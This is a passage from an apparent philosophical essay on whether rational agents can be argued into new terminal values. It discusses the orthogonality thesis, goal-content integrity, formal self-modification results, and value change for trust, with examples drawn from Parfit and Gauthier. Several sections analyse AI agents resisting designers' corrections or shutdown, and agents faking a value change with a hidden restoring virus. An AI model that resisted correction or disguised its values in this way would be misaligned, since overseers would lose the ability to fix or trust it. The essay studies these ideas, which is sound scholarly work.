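- B: two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing;
- Z: those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it down, but still does not accept Z, and points out that Achilles now needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and Achilles declares that logic will now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise tells him to write that down as well. Some months later they have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

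Nobody published a response to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic, according to an introduction to it by Abeles and Moktefi (2017). Yudkowsky argues that Achilles keeps adding sentences, but the Tortoise lacks a process. A mind needs what he calls a dynamic, which adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so it would never come to believe Y, even if someone recited premises to it forever. One reader objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and so on forever. But a dynamic is something a mind does, so the mind does not have to accept it as another premise.

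Yudkowsky then applies this to action. Suppose a mind believes that there is a toddler on the train tracks, and that if a toddler is on the tracks, pulling them off is "fuzzle". The mind can conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the system that controls its actions. Teaching it that acting on fuzzle things is itself fuzzle would only add another belief. Proving to it that minds with the missing dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if it was already disposed to replace its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle.

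The paperclip agent is in the same position with stamps. It could accept that stamps are beautiful, that beautiful things are worth having, and that any decent agent would want some, and still not want any. Something in the agent would have to turn those beliefs into a desire. Some agents may work this way, and a comment under the essay suggests that people do. People act on many things before they have a word for what those things have in common. They learn to call these things "right", and when someone tells them that something else is right, they start acting on that too.

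A defender of the persuasion claim could answer that such people had a single terminal value all along, to do whatever is fuzzle, and have learned only a new fact about what is fuzzle. Sometimes this will be correct. If "fuzzle" means whatever keeps children safe, someone who hears that level-crossing gates are fuzzle has learned about a means of keeping them safe. But if it means whatever the person concludes is worth wanting for its own sake, the answer makes the persuasion claim true by definition.

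### Does it matter if the mind is rational?

Hallquist points out that Yudkowsky's argument applies to mathematics and science as much as to ethics. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". Others expect an event to become less likely the more often it has happened, and take this policy's past failures as evidence that it will work next time. Still others never learn anything. Suppose a mind is certain that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, choosing each one independently with a 1/4 chance of red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it still thinks the next ball has a 1/4 chance of being red, because on its assumptions no ball carries information about the others.

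Hallquist thinks the lack of universally compelling arguments does not refute moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. He was responding in part to people who cited it as a decisive refutation. Some possible minds would never give up young-earth creationism, whatever anyone showed them, but this gives us no reason to doubt that there is a fact about how old the Earth is.

The comparison also weakens Yudkowsky's essay as support for the persuasion claim. If a little gray man were under the transistor that registers acceptance of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, the proof would fail to convince that mind, but nobody would infer that proofs cannot persuade rational agents. The gray man climbs out at time T whether the argument is good or bad, so the mind does not refuse the argument because it has assessed it. A commenter on the essay imagined a similar case,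 in which an upload of himself is attached to a device that resets the upload whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the upload a mind and consider the device external to it.

Another commenter asked who had ever believed in an argument that would convince every mind, since we meet irrational minds every day. The commenter wrote that the position worth attacking is that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind.

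One participant in the discussion of Hallquist's essay replied that this restriction evades the question. If "sufficiently rational" just means able to find our favourite arguments convincing, then those arguments trivially convince every sufficiently rational mind, and the same could be said of an argument that ice cream is delicious. But critics do not have to define rationality this way. Another participant proposed that a sane mind is one with a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. On this definition, a sane mind would use modus ponens because minds without it tend to reach false conclusions.

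The need to survive gives a similar reason. One commenter described a mind which reasons that it does not want to die, that drinking the poison would kill it, and that it should therefore drink the poison. Such a mind would soon die, so minds that function in a complicated world will tend to share some basic logic, whatever else they want. But an agent can sometimes benefit from ignoring a sound argument, as people do when they reject an unpopular truth to stay on good terms with their friends. The commenter could not immediately see how to derive anything interesting about morality from this approach.

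The main difficulty for the critics is that the paperclip agent passes every test of rationality proposed so far. It draws true conclusions, stays alive and gets around obstacles. It may even know exactly which acts people call wrong. One participant said that "Clippy knows what is moral" and just doesn't care. Another claimed that you could convince a sufficiently rational paperclip maximiser that killing people is evil, but that this would not stop it from killing. This commenter called the point the orthogonality thesis when it concerns other minds and "the utility function is not up for grabs" when it concerns ourselves.

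We know that argument won't change the paperclip maximiser's goal because we stipulated its design. Our own design isn't stipulated, so applying the same conclusion to ourselves needs an extra premise. A critic also objected that "rational" here means only instrumentally rational, when most people would call the efficient pursuit of an arbitrary goal monomania. If rationality requires more than pursuing a goal efficiently, the paperclip maximiser may not be rational. On the instrumental definition, though, the critics are wrong to think that some argument would give every rational agent the same goals.

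### What the orthogonality thesis adds

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. His basic reason is that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He makes a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

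One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these would motivate it by themselves. Hume would have denied that beliefs can motivate without a desire. Bostrom finds support in Hume's view but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, the agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

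Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. The orthogonality thesis could still hold, because an agent might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand such facts. A fully rational agent could then adopt a new goal after hearing a good moral argument, while a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser without that faculty could hear the same argument and keep making paperclips. So one can accept the orthogonality thesis and reject the claim that no argument can make a rational agent adopt another's goals.

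The thesis also concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how long they last. An agent that wanted only paperclips on Monday and only stamps on Tuesday, and was equally intelligent on both days, would fit the thesis on each day.

### Some minds, all minds and no minds

Much of the confusion comes from the words "some", "all" and "no". These four statements are easy to run together:

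| Statement | What it would take to show it |
|---|---|
| For every argument, some possible mind rejects it | A dissenter for each argument, perhaps a different one each time |
| Some possible mind rejects every argument | One mind that nothing convinces |
| Some rational agent rejects every argument for adopting another's goals | One rational agent with fixed goals |
| No argument persuades any rational agent to adopt another's goals | A proof that covers every possible rational agent |

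Yudkowsky's gray man shows that for every argument, some possible mind rejects it. It does not follow that any single mind rejects every argument, since a different mind might reject each one. The paperclip agent is more relevant here because it is instrumentally rational, yet no argument will give it a new terminal value. It also supports the orthogonality thesis against anyone who expects great intelligence to make an agent give up a strange goal.

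But the persuasion claim is about all rational agents, so the paperclip agent alone can't establish it. A single rational agent open to persuasion would refute it.

Yudkowsky's count makes it more likely that at least one mind reasons well and can be argued into a new terminal value. Only one such mind has to exist for this to be true, so by his reckoning it has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be true, and each of these is also a chance for the persuasion claim to be false. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he warns against saying that all minds do something, but also against saying "that no minds do something". People who cite him in support of the persuasion claim ignore the second warning. As before, the count is not a proof, since a mind of this kind might be impossible.

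An argument persuades an agent to adopt new values only if the change depends on how good the reasons are, so that the agent would come to value stamps after a good argument and ignore a poor one. Reversing the gray man's job would not meet this condition. A little man who climbed out at time T and set the output to +3 volts would make the mind accept the argument for stamps, but he would do the same for a bad argument or a list of random words, so he would be rewiring the mind rather than persuading it. The agent whose value for stamps rose to w could meet the condition, provided that w depended on the quality of the case for stamps.

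None of this shows how common persuadable agents are, or which kind of agent engineers are likely to build. One participant in the discussion of Hallquist's essay argued that AI researchers are trying to build rational and persuadable systems, not picking minds at random, so the possibility of stubborn minds need not matter much. According to the same participant, this is reason for optimism only if a mind can work out morality or learn it from an argument, and that is the most contentious part. Bostrom cautions that a combination of intelligence and goals may be possible but still hard to build, even for someone who already knows how to produce the intelligence.

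A defender of the persuasion claim could still maintain that an agent whose values respond to argument is not really rational. Perhaps the agent is careless, because letting a stranger's case for stamps change its values makes it worse off by the values it has now. Or there may be no good or bad reasons for terminal values, in which case the agent is responding to rhetoric. Both are substantial claims about rationality, and the expected-utility formula does not settle either.

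## Would a rational agent choose to change its own terminal values?

A rational agent will usually decline to change its terminal values, because it judges the change by its current values, and a future self with different values would do less to serve them. This main argument for value preservation works for agents that meet certain conditions, but many learning systems do not meet them. Its formal version also assumes that nobody else can alter the agent's values.

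### The argument for keeping one's goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all AI systems that can improve themselves will protect their utility functions. A faster algorithm benefits such a system for as long as it runs, but even a slight change to its goals may make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects these systems to study their own code before editing it, and to make explicit any goals that their programmers left implicit in an algorithm. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them.

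Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can change its goal to making stamps. If it keeps its present goal, it will make 100 paperclips and no stamps. If it switches, it will make 10 paperclips before the change takes effect and 100 stamps afterwards.

| | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if only paperclips count | 100 | 10 |
| Utility if only stamps count | 0 | 100 |

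The agent chooses while it still values only paperclips, so it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and keeps its goal. It would do the same if switching led to a million stamps. An agent that started out wanting stamps would refuse to become a paperclip agent for the same reason. The argument therefore applies equally to whatever goal an agent already has, and gives no reason to think the goal is good.

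The agent wants to keep its goal only for an instrumental reason, which is that continuing to want paperclips leads to more paperclips. If an automatic factory were going to produce 100 paperclips whatever the agent did, the agent would not mind changing its goal to stamps.

Bostrom calls the aim of keeping one's final goals "goal-content integrity". It doesn't extend to instrumental goals, so an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips should stop wanting steel if it learns that plastic works better. Bostrom thinks this aim is in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software. If someone deletes the program, a copy with the same goal can keep making paperclips, but the original will stop making them if it survives with a different goal.

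In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, which he regards as bad.

The example may also be convincing partly because Gandhi probably cares about what kind of person he is, which the paperclip agent does not. Suppose Gandhi were going to spend the rest of his life alone in a cell, where he could not hurt anyone. The pill would then cause no murders, but most of us would still expect him to refuse it.

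According to Arbital, an agent may want its future self to share its goals but not know which edits to itself would preserve them. It might then change its goals by mistake, or be too cautious to edit itself at all.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes whether an agent that abandons a goal thereby fails to take the means to any goal it has. A formal model shows that even the simple cases depend on how the agent evaluates its own future.

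### Three ways to judge the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. It then observes something. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent gives each step γ times as much weight as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most it can get is therefore

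1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, with rewards that depend on whether its moves are legal and who wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how its designers set it up to evaluate the future:

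- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its altered self would actually play.

Suppose that good play earns 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The three agents then value the two options as follows.

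| | Keep the chess utility function | Replace it with a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command, because no plan could score higher than 10. After that it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop.

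The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself. It might leave itself alone or damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers tend to build ignorant agents when they treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function because it knows that it would play carelessly after changing it. It would get 0.6 for its present move and 0.1 for each later one, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5.

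The hedonistic agent is not a counterexample to the preservation claim, even though it throws away the goal of winning at chess. It aims at a high score for its future self both before and after the change, and winning was only a way to get one. Omohundro describes a similar chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. It can do this by increasing the number directly, which would gain nothing for a robot that wants to win actual games.

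### Why realistic agents make only harmless changes

A policy is a complete rule for choosing what an agent does after any series of actions and observations, including how to modify itself next. In their main theorem, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best possible one by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will choose equally well by that function, whatever the agent observes.

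The proof is by induction:

1. The first policy chooses optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy in use at some later step also chooses optimally. Part of its choice is which policy to use next.
3. Suppose it picks a next policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this lowers its expected utility.
4. It could have picked the first policy again, which would not choose badly after any observation. So its choice was not optimal after all, which contradicts the second step.
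5. The next policy must therefore choose optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it.

The third step is very strict. A new policy might play perfectly except that it throws away a position worth 5 if the opponent makes one particular reply, which has a one-in-a-million chance. Adopting it would lower the agent's expected value by 0.9 × 5 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000045, and a perfect maximiser would reject it for that reason alone.

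The theorem holds only "on-policy", meaning it covers only situations the agent's own choices lead to. If a chess-playing agent always opens by moving its king's pawn, it might adopt a policy under which it would play terribly after a queen's-pawn opening, which wouldn't matter because it would never open that way.

The theorem also does not quite show that the agent keeps its terminal values. The agent could replace the goal of winning with the goal of making the moves its winning policy would make. It would play just as well, but it would no longer care about winning. The theorem allows this change because it causes no loss under the original utility function. So realistic agents will keep acting in ways that serve their original values, but they might come to hold different ones.

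Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result by also assuming that the agent modifies itself only when this is a strict improvement. He thought this reasonable, since otherwise the effort is pointless. The assumption also rules out swapping winning for winning moves, which improves nothing.

 Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption and let the agent settle ties in any way it likes.

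Everitt and colleagues' result is more useful for safety than Hibbard's because it shows that no optimal realistic agent will harm itself, while Hibbard shows only that an optimal agent can leave itself unchanged. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which are safe if they always break ties by staying as they are but could otherwise turn themselves into anything.

### What the proof assumes

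The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
- It knows which of its actions would change it, and how it would behave afterwards.
- It judges the future by its present utility function.
- Neither its utility function nor the world responds to the change itself, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for changing.
- Only the agent's own actions can change its policy or utility function.

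Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. This makes the theorem stronger, since an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to go wrong.

The last condition in the list matters most for persuasion. In the model, another agent's argument is just something the agent observes. It can change the agent's values only if the agent then decides to adopt new ones, and a realistic agent won't do so if the change would be worse by its present values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases like the preacher's sermon, which might convert people who would rather keep their values, so it cannot be evidence that arguments never change people's values in this way.

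Ordinary learning does not break these conditions, just as a person who learns a new chess opening does not change their values. Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A program using either may respond differently to the same chess position after a thousand games, but Everitt and colleagues count this as following a single policy, because a policy takes the whole history into account.

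Other learning systems do break them. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, can be hedonistic if their designers have them maximise whatever utility they register at each step. Many learners also explore, sometimes trying an action that looks worse to find out more. This usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring. If its designers had planned for its utility function to change as it learned, it might also prevent that change. The theorem does not apply when engineers retrain a system, because the change comes from outside the system.

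If designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. The method takes any goal that places no value on its own survival and constructs a new goal that leads to the same behaviour, except that the agent accepts updates. It requires, among other things, that accepting an update affects only the chance that the goal survives. An agent that met all the conditions in the list would refuse any update that made it serve its present utility function less well, so an agent with the new goal must break at least one of them. Whether an agent protects its goals therefore depends partly on how its designers write them.

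It is also difficult for an agent to foresee the effects of modifying itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always determine whether a program that has some property now will still have it after its next self-modification. This does not prevent an agent from checking particular edits. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial by its present utility function.

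An agent can also damage itself without changing its goals. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses work by Wang and colleagues on self-editing learners, where edits that improve performance now can weaken the ability to learn later. Such a learner might keep the same goals but become worse at noticing its mistakes about how to achieve them.

### How small errors can grow

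One might hope that an agent which is nearly perfect would be nearly as safe as a perfect one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this is not guaranteed. They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε, in expected discounted utility. If it can modify itself, the expected utility it stands to lose from step t onwards can be as large as

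min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent could have obtained.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss of 10 that begins at step 67 counts for only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore adopt a policy that will eventually be useless. An agent that tolerates the same errors but cannot modify itself does not face this growing loss.

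Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in the same way. Suppose a perfect maximiser's utility function differs from the one its designers intended by at most 0.01 per step. With γ at 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. Its goal is slightly wrong, but it will not make changes that look worse by its own utility function. Tětek and colleagues reach similar conclusions about agents with slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount rate.

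These figures are worst cases, not forecasts, and setting ε to zero recovers the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. But they weaken the preservation claim for any agent that makes small mistakes and cares less about the distant future than the present, because such an agent has little reason now to prevent its values from drifting later.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom includes goal-content integrity in a list of things that would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this conflates the claim that something would be useful for a goal with the claim that agents who have the goal will pursue that thing. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also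 values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related point that staying switched on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals taken together. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

Thorstad is writing about power and shutdown, but the same gap appears in predictions about goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects a chess robot to resist anyone who tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. That follows if chess is all it cares about. Now suppose engineers come to turn our paperclip agent into a stamp agent, and it can stop them only by injuring one of them. Suppose also that it gains 1 for each paperclip and loses 1,000 for each person it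 injures:

Resist: 100 − 1,000 = −900

Give in: 10

Keeping its goal would still give it 90 more paperclips, but it lets the engineers go ahead.

Some philosophers have asked what agents with randomly chosen goals would do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines an instrumental goal as convergent, roughly, if an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function is likely to choose the options that serve it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even when desires are random, instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving them. This supports Bostrom, although a bias is weaker than a rule. It is also unclear how well results about random goals apply to agents whose designers chose their goals deliberately. Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem about power, pointing out that an agent acts on the values it has and not on a reshuffled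 version of them.

Thorstad's criticism is weaker against the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which is about an agent's whole utility function rather than one goal among several. It is also weaker against the preservation claim than against predictions that AI systems will fight to keep their goals. Gandhi can refuse the pill just by saying no, without giving anything up. If someone tried to force it on him, violence might be his only way to stop them, and the values that made him refuse the pill might also stop him from fighting.

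## When does an agent gain by changing its values or serving another's?

An agent gains by changing its values when the change itself leads to outcomes that its old values rank higher. This usually happens because other agents notice its values and treat the agent differently. The argument for keeping one's goals leaves out this possibility. An agent can also gain by serving another's goals without adopting them, as people do whenever they trade.

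Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might change its final goals, and adds a fifth in a footnote. Of these, the need to be trusted has attracted the most research.

### Becoming trustworthy

Suppose the paperclip agent and a partner play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each one's payoff is in tonnes of whatever it values.

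| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

The agent gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose they can read each other's values before they choose, and the partner cooperates only with agents that value keeping agreements for its own sake. An agent that values only paperclips still gets 1. If it edits itself to value keeping agreements with such partners, it gets 3, so the edit is better by its present utility function. It would prefer to win the partner's trust and then defect for 5, but the partner would detect this plan and refuse to cooperate.

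The new value has to be strong enough to outweigh the 2 extra tonnes that cheating would bring. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 3 tonnes to the edited agent. Cooperating is then worth 6 if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, while defecting is worth 5 and 1 respectively, so the agent will cooperate either way. The edit is worthwhile even under the old utility function, which assigns no value to keeping agreements, because 3 tonnes of paperclips are better than 1.

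What the agent comes to value also matters. MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that rational agents facing a prisoner's dilemma should revise their preferences, but warns that preferring the outcome in which both cooperate may not be enough. If our agent adds the 3 tonnes only when both cooperate, cooperating is worth 6 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it defects, while defecting is worth 5 or 1. When the agent thinks the partner equally likely to do either, both choices have an expected utility of 3, so it has no reason to favor cooperating. The partner may be in the same position. MacIntosh's agents therefore also prefer the act of cooperating with suitable partners.

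### Three conditions for a useful change

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that they expect to hold in most cases where an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would want to change its utility function:

- it expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change;
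- it cares how other agents will interact with it;
- other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma meets all three conditions. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not meet the second, and Miller and colleagues expect it would probably not change its values.

The third condition is a matter of degree. Suppose the partner reads the agent's values correctly with probability q, cooperates if it thinks the agent is trustworthy, and defects otherwise. A reformed agent that cannot tell when the partner has misread it will always cooperate, so its expected payoff is 3q. An unreformed agent always defects, so its expected payoff is 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q. The agent does better by reforming if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, it does better by keeping its values, because the partner is likely enough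 to misread it and cooperate.

An agent that could fake the change would do better still. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that really changes its utility function, but first hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old function. After the change, the agent would not want the virus to work and might use resources searching for it. Its partners would worry about the virus too, so the possibility of such a trick makes a genuine change less valuable.

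Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could also deter an opponent by adding a desire for retribution to its utility function and letting the opponent know. Taking revenge might harm the agent more than it helped, but if the opponent believed the agent had this desire and stayed away, the agent would have no reason to take revenge.

Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any intelligence could have more or less any goal in *any* environment, from a weak version, on which each combination is possible in *some* environment. Their examples count only against the strong version, so they do not refute the thesis as Bostrom stated it, despite their paper's title. A clever agent surrounded by observant rivals might give up a goal that makes them distrust it, but it could keep that goal if it were alone.

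### Bostrom's other exceptions

Other agents may have preferences about what an agent values. The paperclip agent refused to switch to stamps because that would have meant 10 paperclips instead of 100. Suppose a stamp collector wants the agent to share his passion and promises to make 150 paperclips once it has switched. Switching then leads to 160 paperclips, so the agent accepts. The collector has to make the paperclips himself or arrange for someone else to do it. If he gave the agent steel instead, it would have no reason to make paperclips with it after switching to stamps.

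An agent might also want to frustrate another's preferences. In an example that Miller and colleagues discuss, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It visibly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips, and its enemies respond by making them. This is terrible by the agent's new utility function, but it is just what the agent wanted before the change.

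An agent may also have a terminal value that concerns its own values. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. If it isn't yet compassionate, it has to change its values to get what it wants. Omohundro gives a stranger example, an agent whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. It would do best by overwriting that function, though he doubts that anybody would want to build such an agent.

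An agent might also change its values simply to save memory. Suppose part of the paperclip agent's utility function says how much paperclips on Mars are worth. If that part has a one in a thousand chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then make a difference worth 200 paperclips, keeping it is worth 0.2 paperclips on average. If the agent could use the memory to plan better and make one more paperclip, it should delete the part about Mars. Sometimes the agent loses nothing by deleting. If it wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, it can discard half of its utility function once it has a proof either way. Omohundro thinks that storage will probably not matter much in practice.

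The reason in Bostrom's footnote applies to agents that follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose the paperclip agent believes that a stamp agent in a distant galaxy reasons much as it does. Each can make 100 of the things it wants or 150 of the things the other wants, and neither can affect what the other does. The paperclip agent thinks there is a 90% chance that they will choose alike:

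Make stamps: 0.9 × 150 = 135 paperclips expected

Make paperclips: 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 115 paperclips expected

The paperclip agent might therefore adopt the goal of making stamps, because doing so would be evidence that the distant stamp agent has adopted the goal of making paperclips. Decision theorists who count only an act's effects would reject this reasoning, because making paperclips here adds 100 to the total whatever the stamp agent does.

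### Rational irrationality

Philosophers were discussing cases like these long before anyone applied them to AI. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by visibly limiting their own freedom to choose. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) builds a case on this idea. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless the man opens the safe. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to prove he is serious. If the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. The man remembers Schelling's book and drinks a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

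Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". On his view, a person can have good reason to acquire a motive without having good reason to act on it.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, at least about promises. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier starts from the claim that people who always maximise their own utility tend to end up with less of it than if they accepted some other theory. He recommends becoming a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who will do the same. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire this disposition for its benefits, and then rational to act on it.

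Parfit replies with a story about a desert island. You have a bomb and always carry out your threats, and so have made me your slave. Neither of us can deceive the other. I free myself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since you would gain nothing by threatening such a person. Then one day you forget this and threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut. I ignore you and we both die. It was rational for me to acquire the disposition, but Parfit thinks dying over a coconut is plainly irrational.

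Gauthier then narrowed his view, saying that one need not stick to a disposition after learning that acquiring it did not make one's life go better. In response, Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved my life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make my life go better, but dying for it now still seems absurd. Parfit also imagines that the man in the robbery case burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He points out that this act is rational too if acts are rational whenever they come from a useful disposition.

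Parfit's objection has less force if the agent has changed what it wants. The drugged man still wants to preserve his manuscripts, so burning them defeats his own aim. But an agent that has come to value keeping agreements as an end in itself achieves one of its aims by keeping them. MacIntosh uses this point to defend cooperation without revising the ordinary theory of rational choice. The agent maximises by its old preferences when it changes them, and by its new preferences when it cooperates.

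### Would it be enough to act as if one had the new values?

Bostrom notes that in the evidential case, the agent could get the same result by acting at each moment as if it had the new goal. The paperclip agent's evidence about the distant galaxy comes from making stamps, which it can do without caring about stamps.

Trust is harder to get this way. Gauthier's own example, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is adapted from Hume and involves two farmers, you and me. My crops will be ready next week and yours in two weeks, and we would each do better by harvesting both fields together. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, and I don't care about you. Once you have helped me, I would gain nothing by helping you. You know this, so you won't help me, and we both harvest alone.

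Gauthier thinks I can escape this without changing my aim of having my life go as well as possible. I should compare whole courses of action instead of single acts. The best course open to me is to give you a sincere assurance and then keep it. I would do even better if I gave a sincere assurance and broke it, but I cannot plan that, because an assurance is sincere only if I intend to keep it. So when your crops are ripe I should help you, and I would be acting as if I valued keeping my word.

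MacIntosh doubts that a disposition to return help is stable if I adopt it only because it is useful. I benefit from having the disposition until you help me, and then I benefit from losing it. If usefulness made it rational to acquire, usefulness also makes it rational to drop, and you can foresee this as well as I can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that values only paperclips would still get 5 by defecting at the last moment, so a partner that expects it to maximise paperclips will not trust its plan to cooperate. An agent that has really come to value keeping agreements has no such temptation. Dropping its new values would be a mistake by those values, so the argument for preserving one's goals now gives the agent a reason to keep the value it has just adopted.

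If a third party can enforce agreements, the agent can make itself trustworthy without changing its values. It could leave the third party a deposit worth 3 tonnes of paperclips, which it would lose if it defected. Defecting would then bring 5 − 3 = 2 tonnes, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating.

Merely acting as if it had different values would not work at all for the agent in several of Bostrom's other cases. The stamp collector wants the agent to love stamps, and if he can read its values, he won't pay it for pretending. Someone who wants to be compassionate does not get what they want by imitating compassion. And an agent saves no memory by acting as if it had a simpler utility function while still storing the complicated one.

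If a utility function only summarises an agent's pattern of choices, an agent that would keep its agreements in every possible situation already values keeping them. Acting as if it values them differs from actually valuing them only if utility is something inside the agent that a partner could inspect, or if the agent would break them in some situation.

### Trade and merged utility functions

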